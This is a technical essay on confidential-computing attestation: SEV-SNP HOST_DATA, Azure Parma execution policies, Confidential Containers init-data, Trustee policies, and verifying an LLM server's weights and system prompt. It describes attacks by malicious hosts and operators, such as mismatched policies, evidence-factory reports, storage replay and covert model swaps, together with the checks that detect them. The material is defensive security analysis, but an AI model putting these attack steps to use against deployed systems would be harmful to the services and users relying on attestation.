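To satisfy the verifier, the host can put the hash of P in HOST_DATA but still send Q. The guest agent then finds the mismatch, returns an error and does not adopt Q. The host can't change HOST_DATA in transit because the agent reads it from a report that arrives over the encrypted channel to the AMD Secure Processor.

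The third host supplies the hash of P, sends Q and loads a boot image whose agent skips the comparison. The guest adopts Q, but HOST_DATA still contains the hash of P, so a verifier who checks only that field accepts the report. The launch digest covers the guest's operating system and agent, so a verifier who also compares MEASUREMENT with the digest of the proper image rejects it.

The host could also start one honest guest and one rigged guest, then connect the customer to the rigged one while forwarding reports from the honest one. The verifier prevents this by checking that REPORT_DATA in the report contains the hash of the public key used at the other end of the connection. The rigged guest can't use the honest guest's public key for the connection because it doesn't have the matching private key.

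A bug in an honest host can also leave the wrong value in HOST_DATA. Lendacky (2022), reviewing a draft of SEV-SNP support for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, found that the code accepted 32 bytes of host data but never copied them into the launch command. The draft first filled the command's memory with zeroes, so every report would have shown zeroes in HOST_DATA. With both checks in place, the bug would have stopped guests from working but would not have let a wrong policy through.

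The same checks work for any document whose hash fits in the field. The open-source project Confidential Containers applies them to a general configuration document called init-data.

### What a verifier on Azure sees

A verifier can examine the report directly or send it to Microsoft Azure Attestation, a service that checks it and returns the contents as a signed token with named entries, called claims. (Azure's ordinary confidential virtual machines use a virtual TPM to record what they load.) Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances* contains a complete sample token. These are the claims that matter most for a policy:

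| Claim | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x-ms-sevsnpvm-hostdata | 670fff86…8f6f | HOST_DATA, the SHA-256 hash of the policy |
| x-ms-sevsnpvm-launchmeasurement | a1e1a4b6…d0fb | The launch digest |
| x-ms-sevsnpvm-uvm-endorsement | The same digest, with the version number 100 | Microsoft's endorsement of the boot image |
| x-ms-compliance-status | azure-compliant-uvm | The service's finding that the boot image is an approved one |
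| x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable | false | Whether the host may debug the guest |
| x-ms-sevsnpvm-reportdata | 7ab000a3…14f1, then 32 zero bytes | REPORT_DATA |

"UVM" stands for utility virtual machine, Microsoft's name for the guest that holds a group of containers. The token also has a claim called x-ms-policy-hash, which is a hash of the attestation service's own rules for judging reports, not of the execution policy. The customer should read the execution policy, compute its hash themselves, and compare the result with the hostdata claim.

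The sample token is valid for eight hours. HOST_DATA and the launch digest can't change while the guest is running, but the token doesn't show whether the guest is still running.

Microsoft owns both the host and the service that issues the token. Customers who would rather not rely on the service can use an open-source sidecar to get the raw report and check AMD's signature themselves. They also need the expected launch digest. According to the documentation for Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which is for services that several organisations govern together, Azure places two files in a directory that the container can read. One contains the policy in Base64, and the other is a signed document that gives the launch digest of the boot image. CCF checks both against the report.

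So even a customer who avoids the attestation service trusts Microsoft to sign only boot images whose agent makes the comparison. The agent's source code is public, so outsiders can read the check, but they would need a reproducible build of the image to connect that code to a particular digest.

To handle updates, a CCF service keeps a list of acceptable HOST_DATA values. Its members vote to add a new value before they introduce a new version of the software, and they can vote to remove the old value afterwards. Until they remove it, a guest with the old policy can still join.

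### The claim about all future states

Johnson and colleagues say that a report with a policy hash amounts to "an inductive proof over all future states of the container group". An inductive proof shows that something holds at the start and that no step can break it, so it holds after any number of steps. Here the start is the guest just after launch, when the report fixes the operating system, the agent and the policy. Each step is one of the 17 actions, which the agent performs only if the policy's rule allows it. Nobody can change the rules after launch without changing HOST_DATA. So if no single allowed action can break the containers' integrity or leak their data, no sequence of them can.

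The argument depends mostly on its second part, which Johnson and colleagues support by saying that they designed the rules carefully. They present no formal model of the agent and no machine-checked proof. Whether an action is safe also depends on the customer's policy. A policy that allows any command has a valid hash, and reports from a guest that enforces it pass both checks. Less obviously, if the policy lets the host collect the model server's output and the server prints each request, the host can read users' prompts without breaking a rule.

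In a 2024 article, *Confidential Container Groups*, the same researchers call the property a "security invariant" and add two caveats. Parma can't protect users from a compromised container that the customer has listed in the policy, and the protection is only as good as the checks that customers and their users do.

A model server could still change its weights without the agent's permission, because the 17 actions are requests from the host and don't cover what programs inside a container do. If the server has a feature for downloading a new model and switching to it, an administrator can use it to make the server fetch the file over the network, write it to the scratch space and load it, and the agent never receives a request. The policy describes all future states of the group only in that it limits what the host can add. To rule out a change of weights, the verifier must also know that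 the listed server program loads only the weights in its layer.

Storage is another weak point. Johnson and colleagues write that Parma detects any tampering with data, but they later acknowledge that its integrity checks on writable disks don't detect replay. A host can save an old block with its valid check value and restore both later. For scratch space, this can only happen within the life of one guest, because the key disappears with the guest. Encrypted storage that outlives the guest is more exposed. If the operator updates secret weights in place under the same key, the host could return the older version. Read-only layers don't have this problem, since dm-verity checks every block against a fixed root hash. Johnson and colleagues considered a hash tree for writable disks but judged it too slow, because every write would have to update the hashes up to the root.

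Parma's argument also assumes that the guest's software works as intended, including a full Linux kernel, much of which a container host doesn't need. Its threat model excludes side-channel attacks, such as learning secrets from timing.

Microsoft has disclosed several flaws in the Azure product since then. In February, Microsoft (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-21522, a command-injection flaw that let an attacker insert commands into text that the software treats as data. It affected versions from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 1.2.8. In March, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-23651, in which a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) accepted more than it should. According to their entries, both flaws have a severity of 6.7 out of 10 and require an attacker who already has high privileges. Microsoft also reported an insecure default setting that could leak information and a fourth flaw, which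 it rated as critical, that let attackers gain privileges.

The entries for the first two flaws identify the faulty component only as "Azure Compute Gallery", so it is unclear whether the flaws let a host bypass an execution policy. However, a pattern that accepts too much is the kind of error that would matter in software that matches commands against a policy. A flaw in the guest agent would also leave HOST_DATA unchanged. The fix would produce a new boot image with a new launch digest, and verifiers would have to stop accepting the old digest. They can do this by setting a minimum for the version number in Microsoft's endorsement.

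### Benchmarks with and without the policy

Johnson and colleagues ran each workload in an ordinary container, in the same container under SEV-SNP, and under SEV-SNP with an execution policy. The test machine was a Dell server with a 32-core AMD EPYC 7543P processor and 128 GB of memory. It ran Windows Server 2022 and an offline copy of Azure's container software, and the guests ran a patched Linux 5.15. A second machine of the same kind generated the load over a 10-gigabit network, so that generating it didn't take processor time from the guest.

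| Workload | What they measured | Loss under SEV-SNP | Further loss with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx, a web server | Response time | Noticeable, but without a percentage | Under 1% |
| redis, an in-memory database | Requests per second | 18% | 1% |
| SPEC2017, a set of computing tasks | Speed score | 13.1% | 0.3 percentage points |
| Nvidia Triton, a server for machine-learning models | Inferences per second | 26% | 1% |

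For nginx, they simulated 100 users making 200 requests per second for a minute, 20 times for each configuration. The differences between configurations were so small that they showed up reliably only in the pooled results. For redis, they used 25 clients and 12 kinds of operation. The average rate fell from 68,000 requests per second to 56,000 under SEV-SNP and 55,000 with the policy.

Individual SPEC programs lost between 1% and 38% of their performance. The worst affected, omnetpp, reads and writes a lot of data on the encrypted scratch disk. Johnson and colleagues attribute most of the loss in the other programs to memory access. When the processor has to look up where a page of memory is, SEV-SNP adds a check that the page belongs to the guest, and programs that access scattered locations across a large memory trigger many such lookups.

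The policy's low overhead is plausible because the agent consults it only when the host requests an action. Once the containers are running, a web server or database can answer thousands of requests without the host requesting any action. The benchmarks measured this steady state. Johnson and colleagues do not report how much longer a container group takes to start with a policy.

The Triton test is closest to an AI service. It ran two containers, an unmodified Triton server and the sidecar that opened the encrypted storage holding the model, while one to four clients sent requests continuously. Johnson and colleagues took the median of three trials. They don't name the model or mention a GPU in their description of the test machine, so the 26% is a poor guide to the overhead of serving a large language model on GPUs.

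### HOST_DATA and storage keys

A guest loses its memory contents when it stops. To keep data on disk between runs, it needs a key that a later guest can obtain but the host can't. One source is the AMD Secure Processor, which derives keys for guests. On Linux, a guest requests one with the SNP_GET_DERIVED_KEY operation. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* says these keys can be used for sealing, which means encrypting data so that only a suitable guest can read it.

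AMD sets out what goes into such a key in chapter 7.2 of its specification:

| Always included | Included if the guest asks |
|---|---|
| The root key, usually one unique to the chip | The launch digest |
| HOST_DATA | The launch policy (the switches that permit debugging, for example) |
| The privilege level (VMPL) that the guest selects | The family and image identifiers |
| The owner's author key, or the ID key if there is no author key | The guest's security version number |
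| The list of options that the guest chose | The version of AMD's firmware |

HOST_DATA is always an input to the sealing key, so two customers who use the same boot image with different execution policies can't read each other's sealed data, even on the same chip.

HOST_DATA doesn't protect a derived key from the host, because the host can give any guest the same 32 bytes. If the guest agent seals data with a key derived without the launch digest, the host can start its own boot image on the same chip with the customer's HOST_DATA, request a key with the same options and read the data. If the derivation includes the launch digest, the host's image gets a different key.

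The derived key should also depend on the launch policy. Otherwise, the host could start the customer's image with the same HOST_DATA but a launch policy that allows debugging, wait for the guest to derive the key, and read the key from its memory. A guest should set bits 0 and 3 of the field that selects the key's optional inputs, which gives the value 9. An Identity Block also helps because the derived key then depends on the owner's key, which the host can't use to sign a block for another image or launch policy.

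Including HOST_DATA in the key derivation has a drawback for an operator who changes the policy often. A chat service might seal its users' conversation histories with a derived key. If the operator then edits the system prompt in the policy, the next guest gets a different key and can't read the histories. Moving to another machine has the same effect if the key comes from the chip.

In Parma, the keys for persistent data come from a key service outside the guest. A container generates a key pair and puts the hash of the public key in REPORT_DATA. The attestation service checks the report and issues a token. The key service compares the token with its own rule, which lists the acceptable launch digest and HOST_DATA. If they match, the key service encrypts the storage key with the container's public key and sends it back. Containers running under a new policy can open old data once someone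 adds the policy's hash to the rule.

Someone has to make that change for every new policy, which Johnson and colleagues count among Parma's limitations. If a container image needs an urgent security fix, its layers get new root hashes, so the customer has to issue a new execution policy and update every key service that relied on the old one. Johnson and colleagues suggest researching looser policies, but a verifier can learn less about what is running from a looser policy's hash.

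## Init-data in Confidential Containers

Parma puts only the hash of an execution policy into HOST_DATA. The open-source project Confidential Containers hashes a larger document called init-data, which contains the policy and other entries. The project runs containers under Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods, and administrators direct it through central services called the control plane.

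Confidential Containers uses Kata Containers, which gives every pod its own virtual machine. Kata's runtime on the host creates the guest and sends it requests, which the Kata agent inside the guest carries out. The runtime and agent correspond to the shim and guest agent in Parma. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe a reference architecture that uses Kata to run AI workloads on GPUs.

### One guest image for every pod

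All pods can start from the same guest image. *Building Trust into OS images* (Confidential Containers, 2024) describes it as a minimal Linux system that holds the Kata agent and some attestation tools. Anyone who relies on the image must trust its firmware, kernel, kernel command line and root filesystem. Even if a thousand customers use one image, verifiers need only one launch digest for each machine size and processor model.

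Some settings differ from customer to customer. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* lists the addresses and certificates of the services that hold a customer's keys, the agent policy (the project's name for an execution policy), and settings for fetching container images, such as proxies. If these were in the image, two customers with different key services would need two images. Kulke's *Policing a Sandbox* also treats the integrity of the operating-system image and the integrity of the more dynamic part of a container's life as separate problems.

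Such settings can also go on the kernel command line. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* shows a line in the pod's description that adds the key service's address to the guest's command line. With direct Linux boot and kernel hashes, each address then produces a different launch digest, whereas putting the address in init-data does not change the digest.

In *The Mystery of the KBS Identity* (2022), fitzthum objected to using HOST_DATA in Confidential Containers. The project, he wrote, measures the generic guest first and then the containers, so that any container can run in the same guest. He argued that a value that changes with every deployment fits poorly with a generic measurement and a simple verifier, but acknowledged that HOST_DATA is a separate field, so changing it does not affect the rest of the report. Using it does give the verifier a second value to track.

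### What the document contains

The format is short. Confidential Containers' *Initdata Specification* defines three fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| version | The version of the format, currently 0.1.0 |
| algorithm | The hash function, typically sha-256, sha-384 or sha-512 |
| data | A list of named entries, each of them a piece of text |

The usual entries are three small files. `policy.rego` holds the agent policy. `aa.toml` configures the Attestation Agent, the program in the guest that obtains reports and sends them to a verifier. `cdh.toml` configures the Confidential Data Hub, which fetches secrets and downloads and decrypts container images. For the small language-model service, a shortened document could look like this (with invented values):

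```
algorithm = "sha384"
version = "0.1.0"

[data]
"policy.rego" = '''
package agent_policy
default StartContainerRequest := true
default ExecProcessRequest := false
default ReadStreamRequest := false
default CreateContainerRequest := false

CreateContainerRequest if {
  some storage in input.storages
  storage.source == "registry.example/llm@sha256:52ac…8807"
}
'''
"aa.toml" = '''
[token_configs.kbs]
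url = "https://keys.example:8080"
'''
"cdh.toml" = '''
[kbc]
name = "cc_kbc"
url = "https://keys.example:8080"
'''
```

This policy lets the host create a container only if the request includes the image with the given hash. It denies requests to run another command in the container or to read its output. A real policy needs more lines, which the genpolicy tool can write from the pod's description. Confidential Containers advises operators to review the result before using it in production.

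A policy in init-data overrides the one built into the guest image, according to kvant.cloud's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026). The built-in policy may be permissive. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, in the documentation for its Kubernetes distribution, warns against using the permissive default in production. It tells operators to at least disable ExecProcessRequest, because a cluster administrator could otherwise run commands inside the container. With release 1.11, Red Hat announced a restrictive default policy that blocks such commands.

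### The host can read it

The host receives init-data as plain text and passes it to the guest. The specification states that init-data has integrity protection but not confidentiality. Red Hat's chapter nevertheless describes init-data as a way to start a pod with "sensitive or workload-specific data". An operator who therefore included a password would reveal it to the host and to anyone else who can read the pod's description.

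Secrets should come from the key service after attestation. If the system prompt is secret, the operator can put only its hash in the policy and have the server check the prompt once it arrives. Anyone could discover a short prompt by hashing likely candidates and comparing the results with the hash in the policy. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random value to the prompt file before hashing it.

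### From the file to HOST_DATA

1. The operator compresses the TOML file and turns it into plain text, for instance with `gzip < initdata.toml | base64 -w0`.
2. The operator pastes the result into the pod's description as an annotation, a named note attached to the pod. Its name is `io.katacontainers.config.hypervisor.cc_init_data`.
3. Kata's runtime on the host recovers the TOML file, hashes it with the algorithm that the file specifies, fits the hash to 32 bytes and supplies it as HOST_DATA at the end of the launch. It also delivers the document to the guest. (The specification leaves the means of delivery to each project.)
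4. The Attestation Agent hashes the document it has received and compares the result with HOST_DATA. If they differ, the pod fails to start.
5. The Kata agent begins to enforce the policy, and the other programs in the guest read their own settings.
6. When the pod needs a secret, the Attestation Agent obtains a report and sends it to the key service. It can send the init-data along with it.

The hash covers the TOML file, so it doesn't matter if two compression programs produce different Base64 text from the same file.

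As in Parma, the host's value is useful only because both the guest and the verifier check it. Step 4, as Confidential Containers describes it, covers a document that doesn't match the hash, but a host could also supply the correct hash and no document. Whether the guest then stops or continues under its built-in policy depends on the code in the image, and a verifier who relies on init-data should find out which it does. A strict built-in policy limits the damage in either case.

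### Fitting a hash into 32 bytes

If a hash is too long for the field, the specification's rule is to cut bytes off the end until it fits. On SEV-SNP, a SHA-384 hash loses its last 16 bytes. If the field is longer than the hash, the host adds zero bytes at the end. (The specification gives the number of zeroes as the hash length minus the field length, which would be negative. The intended subtraction is clearly the other way round.)

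Truncating the hash from 384 to 256 bits makes it easier to attack in theory. An attacker needs about 2^(n/2) attempts to find two documents with the same n-bit hash, because each new document can match any earlier one. That is 2^192 attempts for the full 384 bits and 2^128 for the remaining 256. At 10^21 hashes a second, 2^128 attempts would take about 11 billion years.

Even this figure applies only to someone who writes both documents, such as an operator who wants a strict policy to show customers and a loose one with the same hash to run. A host that wants to replace somebody else's document has to match that document's hash, which takes about 2^256 attempts.

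Mistakes are a more practical worry. The first 32 bytes of a SHA-384 hash have nothing in common with the SHA-256 hash of the same file, so a verifier who picks the wrong function rejects a good guest. The bug report Red Hat's *initdata handling for bare metal* complained that the company's instructions used both sha384 and sha256. The Go package in pkg.go.dev's *initdata* (2026) generates init-data with SHA-256 by default, which fits without any cutting. For the example above, a verifier can compute the expected HOST_DATA with:

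```
sha384sum initdata.toml | cut -c1-64
```

The 64 characters that remain are 32 bytes in hexadecimal notation.

The hash also depends on how the operator writes the document down. The specification allows JSON, TOML, YAML or any other format that can express named entries. Here is the same content in two of them:

```
{"algorithm": "sha384", "version": "0.1.0", "data": {"key1": "value1"}}
```

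```
algorithm = "sha384"
version = "0.1.0"
[data]
"key1" = '''value1'''
```

Two init-data files can give a program identical settings but have different hashes because their bytes differ. Confidential Containers uses TOML for init-data. As with any manifest, a verifier needs an exact copy of the original file.

The specification is slightly inconsistent about what to hash. Its glossary defines the digest as the hash of the data part alone, while its section on calculating the digest applies the hash function to the whole document. The project's *Init-Data* page also refers to a digest of the TOML file, so hashing the whole document is safer.

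Other hardware has fields for the same purpose: MRCONFIGID on Intel TDX (48 bytes), CONFIGID on Intel SGX (64), the realm personalization value on Arm CCA (64) and user_data on IBM Secure Execution (256).

### The verifier's rule in Trustee

Trustee is the project's own verifier and key service. The operator runs it somewhere they trust, outside the host's reach. Its Attestation Service examines reports, and its Key Broker Service (KBS) hands out secrets. With the agent policy in the guest, this makes three policies, which are easy to confuse:

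| Policy | What enforces it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent policy | The Kata agent, in the guest | Which of the host's requests the agent carries out |
| Attestation policy | The Attestation Service | How the values in a report compare with the reference values |
| Resource policy | The KBS | Which guests receive which secrets |

The Attestation Service first checks the signature on the report, and that the init-data matches HOST_DATA. It then applies the attestation policy and issues a token with the outcome. The token can include the contents of the init-data as `init_data_claims`, so the resource policy can refer to individual entries. A rule that releases the key for the model's weights might read as follows (the last entry name and its value are invented):

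```
default allow = false

allow if {
  cpu := input["submods"]["cpu0"]
  cpu["ear.status"] == "affirming"
  claims := cpu["ear.veraison.annotated-evidence"]["init_data_claims"]
  claims["workload-class"] == "llm-chat"
}
```

The status "affirming" means the guest passed the attestation policy, which generally covers how a guest boots. Requirements for a particular workload belong in the resource policy. Operators have to write that policy themselves, because the default one releases secrets to any guest whose evidence doesn't come from the project's test program. Under the default policy, someone else's SEV-SNP guest running a different image could obtain the key.

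The documentation calls the processor's part of the token `cpu` in one place and `cpu0` in its examples. A rule that uses the wrong name never matches, so the KBS withholds the secret, which is inconvenient for the operator but safe.

An entry such as a workload class doesn't identify a policy, since anyone can write the same class into a document with looser rules. To accept only one exact policy, the resource policy has to check the init-data hash, and the operator has to update the expected hash whenever the init-data changes. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad et al., 2026) tries to avoid these updates by examining what the policy allows. A policy from genpolicy combines rules, which are the same for everyone who uses the same template, with data specific to the deployment. The TrustMee verifier checks the init-data against HOST_DATA, hashes the rules and looks for that hash on a list of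 approved templates. It then reads the permitted images, commands and debug settings from the deployment data.

If the operator changes an image, the verifier reports the new image without needing a new reference value for the whole policy. If the rules aren't on the approved list, the verifier still reports the images and commands but marks the template as unapproved, and the final policy determines whether the template is accepted. The verification code arrives with the evidence and runs in a sandbox, so the verifier also has to decide whose code to trust. Running this code added less than 3 milliseconds for SEV-SNP when the host accelerated the cryptography.

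Sadri Sinaki and colleagues say that Trustee's rules have access only to an opaque hash of the agent policy, but according to Trustee's documentation, resource policies can check individual fields of the init-data. The difference may come from the version Sadri Sinaki and colleagues used or from which of Trustee's two policies they meant. An operator can find out which account applies to their own installation by inspecting a token from it.

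If the operator of an AI service publishes the TOML file, users can check the file without Trustee. They can read the policy, hash the file and compare the hash with HOST_DATA in a report from the guest, after the usual checks on the report's signature, launch digest and debug bit.

### Evidence factories

Sharing a guest image can weaken security. Suppose a bank and an attacker both run pods from the same image, neither uses init-data, and the bank's key service accepts every attestation report with that image's launch digest. The service would then accept reports from the attacker's pod too.

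1. The attacker starts a pod of their own in the normal way.
2. They contact the bank's key service, which sends them a random number.
3. A program in the attacker's pod requests a report with that number and the attacker's own public key in REPORT_DATA.
4. The key service finds a valid signature and the expected launch digest, so it encrypts the bank's secrets with the attacker's key.

The attacker's attestation report is genuine because their pod is a real SEV-SNP guest that boots the approved image. The report contains nothing about who started the pod or which containers it runs. Feldman-Fitzthum called this an "Evidence Factory" attack in *Confidential Containers and the Pitfalls of Runtime Attestation*. According to the abstract of a Linux Plumbers Conference session, the attack can compromise an entire service, not just one guest.

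For step 3, the attacker's program must obtain reports with REPORT_DATA of its choice. According to Confidential Containers' *Get Attestation*, an optional setting on the kernel command line allows this by making reports available to containers at a local web address. Without that setting, the attacker has to break out of the container into the guest around it. But because the pod is theirs, they can try as often as they like without anyone else noticing.

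For an AI service, the operator may be the one who gains from this. Suppose the operator promises customers model A but also runs a pod with the cheaper model B. A customer who checks only the launch digest can't tell the two pods apart.

Init-data separates them, because pods with different documents have different values in HOST_DATA. In early 2023 fitzthum listed four ways to deal with identity:

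| What identifies the guest | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The simplest verifier, but open to evidence factories |
| The client, for example through its key service's public key | Only that key service accepts the report |
| The workload | Others can judge the report without contacting the operator's key service |
| Each individual guest | The most precise, with the most records to keep |

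At the time he favoured supporting both the first and the third. For the first, before any container starts, the guest would wipe the secret keys it uses to talk to the AMD Secure Processor. After that, neither the guest nor an intruder could obtain another report. This doesn't suit an AI service whose customers expect fresh reports while the model is running.

The contents of the init-data document matter because it isn't secret. An attacker who controls the host, or works with whoever does, can copy the bank's TOML file and start a guest with the same HOST_DATA. If the file contains only an identifier and a policy that allows everything, the attacker can run their own program in that guest and collect valid reports. A policy that allows only the bank's images, with fixed commands, limits the copied guest to running what the bank's own pods run.

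In the discussion under fitzthum's text, mingweishih raised the same question, pointing out that if HOST_DATA held only the key service's public key, any pod on the same host could obtain the secret. Fitzthum's solution was to keep containers from starting until the guest had contacted the key service identified by HOST_DATA. The key service could then send rules about which images to accept.

He also explained why the key in HOST_DATA doesn't help the guest. A malicious host can redirect the guest to a false key service and put that service's key into HOST_DATA. Every check inside the guest then passes, and only the false service could reject the guest. The guest can identify the real service when it receives secrets that only that service has. Customers of an AI service, however, know which HOST_DATA value to expect, so they can reject a guest that the host has redirected.

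### Recording and enforcing

Operators can add whatever they like to the data part of init-data, so it is tempting to paste the manifest from the first section under a name of its own:

```
"model-manifest" = '''
weights        dm-verity root   9b1f04…c7e4
server         sha256           52acd1…8807
system-prompt  sha256           d80e6a…193b
'''
```

The hash of a `model-manifest` entry in init-data contributes to HOST_DATA and can't change while the guest runs. Trustee's rules may refer to the entry, and customers can read it. But the standard programs in the guest look for the three usual entries, and none of them uses `model-manifest`. If the server loads different weights, the pod keeps running and its reports look the same as before. The entry is therefore evidence of what the operator claimed at launch, but not of which model is in memory. It still has some value, because the operator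 can't give two customers of the same guest different manifests or quietly revise the claim afterwards.

For the guest to enforce a requirement, the operator has to express it in a form that a program in the guest acts on, such as the agent policy. An image reference that ends in a SHA-256 hash identifies the image by the hash of its list of layers, so changing any file in the image changes the reference. If the image contains the weights, the reference covers them too.

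The example policy earlier in this section isn't sufficient. It follows the pattern of the sample in the project's documentation, and its rule accepts any request that lists the approved image among its storages. It doesn't check the command, arguments or environment variables, so if the system prompt is in an environment variable, the host can start the approved image with a different prompt. The rule should check all three.

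| Where the hash of the weights is | Is it committed in HOST_DATA? | What happens if the server loads other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Under an entry that no program reads | Yes | Nothing |
| Under such an entry, with a Trustee rule that requires it | Yes | Nothing, although a pod with a different manifest gets no key |
| In the image reference that the agent policy requires | Yes | The agent refuses an image with other weights, but doesn't stop a server that downloads some |
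| In an argument that the agent policy requires, with a server that checks it | Yes | The server stops |

The last row works only if the server makes the check, so verifiers need to trust the server program, and the policy has to fix that program's hash as well.

Another participant in the discussion, bodzhang, noted that attestation here covers the containers the guest is allowed to load, not those it is running. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) makes the stronger criticism that Confidential Containers attests the guest's operating system but doesn't measure the contents of container images or the pod's description. This is accurate for a pod without init-data. A strict policy narrows the gap considerably, because the verifier can work out from it which images and commands are possible. But if the policy allows five images, the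 report doesn't show which of them the host has started.

The developers considered the alternative of logging each container as it starts. In the same discussion, danmihai1 objected that Kubernetes can restart a pod's containers after attestation, and that a log sent to the verifier beforehand can't include the restart. A policy covers restarts in advance and can also allow harmless variation. If a customer accepts any of four search paths for programs, one policy can list all four and still have a single hash. Fitzthum replied that a verifier can check a log against the same policy, entry by entry, though he conceded that he needed to think more about what happens after attestation.

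### Bare metal and peer pods

So far the host has been bare metal, meaning a physical machine that starts SEV-SNP guests itself. Many Kubernetes clusters run on rented virtual machines, which often can't do this. In that case, Confidential Containers uses peer pods, where Kata's runtime calls the cloud provider's API to create a confidential virtual machine elsewhere and runs the pod in it. The FOSDEM talk *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* (2025) describes this as a remote hypervisor.

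On cloud platforms where attestation goes through a virtual TPM, the Attestation Agent adds the hash of the init-data to one of the TPM's registers, PCR 8. A TPM never simply overwrites such a register. It computes a new value from the old one and the addition:

```
PCR8 after = SHA-256( PCR8 before | hash of init-data )
```

If the register started at zero and nothing else has used it, a verifier can compute the expected value from 32 zero bytes and the hash.

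| | Bare-metal SEV-SNP | Peer pod with a virtual TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Where the hash goes | HOST_DATA | PCR 8 |
| Who puts it there | The host, at the end of the launch | The Attestation Agent, after launch |
| If the host delivers the wrong document | The pod fails to start, or HOST_DATA is wrong | PCR 8 has an unexpected value |
| Can it change later? | No | Yes, but only through further additions |
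| What else the verifier trusts | The code in the guest that makes the comparison | The virtual TPM and the code that adds the hash |

On a peer pod of this kind, the guest has no independent value to compare the document with. It records whatever it received, so a wrong policy is detected only when a verifier checks PCR 8. The specification therefore calls for such platforms to extend PCR 8 before they use the init-data. Trustee's documentation also restricts `init_data_claims` in rules to platforms with a hardware field for the hash, so an operator who moves from bare metal to peer pods may have to rewrite their rules.

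Administrators can also set init-data for many peer pods at once. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Deploying confidential containers on Azure*, they can put a default init-data document in the cluster's configuration, and a document in a pod's own description overrides it. If a pod has no document of its own, its PCR 8 changes when somebody else edits the default.

The documentation is inconsistent about where init-data works. *Get Attestation* recommends it as a defence against evidence factories but says that only peer pods support it. That restriction is out of date, although the page was last edited in February 2026, to fix its formatting. The project's *Init-Data* page describes the HOST_DATA route for SEV-SNP, and Red Hat (2026) presents measured init-data as part of its bare-metal product. Red Hat's bug report had earlier pointed out that the bare-metal instructions referred to PCRs,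 which don't exist there.

Kata Containers 4.0.0, released in July 2026, replaced the host's runtime with a new one written in Rust. Vancsa (2026), in *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime*, says that it provides the same functionality as earlier versions. Because the runtime computes the hash and supplies HOST_DATA, an operator who upgrades should still test both checks. To test the verifier's check, they can add a space to the TOML file so that its hash is no longer on Trustee's list, then start the pod and see whether Trustee withholds the key. To test the guest's check, they need a host they control, where they can make the runtime supply the hash of one document and deliver another. The pod should then fail to start.

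## A language-model server: from weight files to one hash

In this example, a chat service runs Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a SEV-SNP machine with four NVIDIA GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 140 GB. The operator serves the model with vLLM, an open-source inference server, and wants users to be able to check the weights, server image, start-up arguments and system prompt. The prompt will change often, so the operator keeps one boot image for all versions and commits to everything else through HOST_DATA.

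vLLM expects the system prompt in each request, along with the user's text. In this example, a small gateway program in the server image adds it. If the operator's website added the prompt before the request reached the guest, the report couldn't show users anything about it.

### The manifest and its bytes

The weights need an entry because an operator can save money by serving a smaller version without telling users. AWS documents an 8-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B that takes about 70 GB, half the size of the original, and is slightly less accurate. Users would struggle to detect the swap from the answers, but the smaller version's files have a different hash.

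The arguments need an entry because they change what the server does with the same files. A recipe in vLLM's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* includes `--max-model-len 16384`, which limits the model to 16,384 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, although it can handle 128,000 according to Tinfoil's *Llama 3.3 70B*. With `--quantization fp8`, vLLM converts the weights to 8 bits as it loads them, without changing the files on disk or their hash. The model name that the server reports to users is not evidence of what it is running, because `--served-model-name` can set that name to any text.

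Here is a manifest for the service, with invented hashes:

```
{
  "version": 1,
  "weights": {
    "source": "meta-llama/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct@3e9a17…d04c",
    "root_hash": "9b1f04…c7e4",
    "salt": "5d2e70…81bb",
    "data_blocks": 34179688
  },
  "server": {
    "image": "registry.example/chat@sha256:52acd1…8807",
    "args": ["--model", "/weights", "--max-model-len", "131072",
             "--tensor-parallel-size", "4", "--port", "8000"]
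  },
  "system_prompt": { "salted_sha256": "e41b7c…05d2" }
}
```

JSON allows many ways of writing the same content, so the operator has to fix one. For this file, the rules could be UTF-8 text, two spaces of indentation, entries in the order shown, and a single line-feed byte after every line, including the last. A program that reads the JSON and writes it out again may change the spacing, so the guest should hash the bytes it received before parsing them.

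If a JSON manifest contains the key `root_hash` twice, some programs use the first value and others the last. A user's program could then display the hash of the correct weights while the guest opened a disk with different ones, even though both computed the same hash for the manifest. The guest should reject a manifest with repeated keys.

The prompt's hash also depends on its exact bytes. The "é" in "café" can be one character (bytes C3 A9) or an "e" followed by a separate accent (65 CC 81). The two forms look identical on screen but have different hashes, so the operator should hash the prompt file exactly as the gateway will read it.

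QEMU takes HOST_DATA as Base64 text, which this command produces:

```
openssl dgst -sha256 -binary manifest.json | base64
```

The result goes into the host's launch settings, shortened here:

```
-object sev-snp-guest,policy=0x30000,kernel-hashes=on,host-data=…
```

The policy value leaves bit 19 at zero, so the host can't debug the guest. A user with the manifest runs `sha256sum manifest.json` and compares the 64-character hash with HOST_DATA in the report, which most tools also print in hexadecimal. In a Kata pod, the manifest would instead be an entry in the init-data document, and the user would need that whole document to compute the hash.

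### Hiding a short prompt

Suppose the operator considers the prompt a trade secret and publishes only its plain SHA-256 hash. A competitor suspects that it follows the template "You are the assistant of [company]. Answer in [language]. Never mention [topic]." With 1,000 companies, 20 languages and 500 topics, there are 10 million candidates. At an assumed speed of 10 million short hashes a second, one processor core can try them all in a second, and a match reveals the exact prompt. A long prompt is safer, unless the competitor already knows all but one line.

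Leaving the hash out of the published manifest doesn't help much. HOST_DATA appears in every report, so a competitor who knows the other entries can build a complete manifest for each candidate and compare the manifest's hash with that value.

The remedy is to hash a random salt together with the prompt:

```
head -c 32 /dev/urandom > salt.bin
cat salt.bin prompt.txt | sha256sum
```

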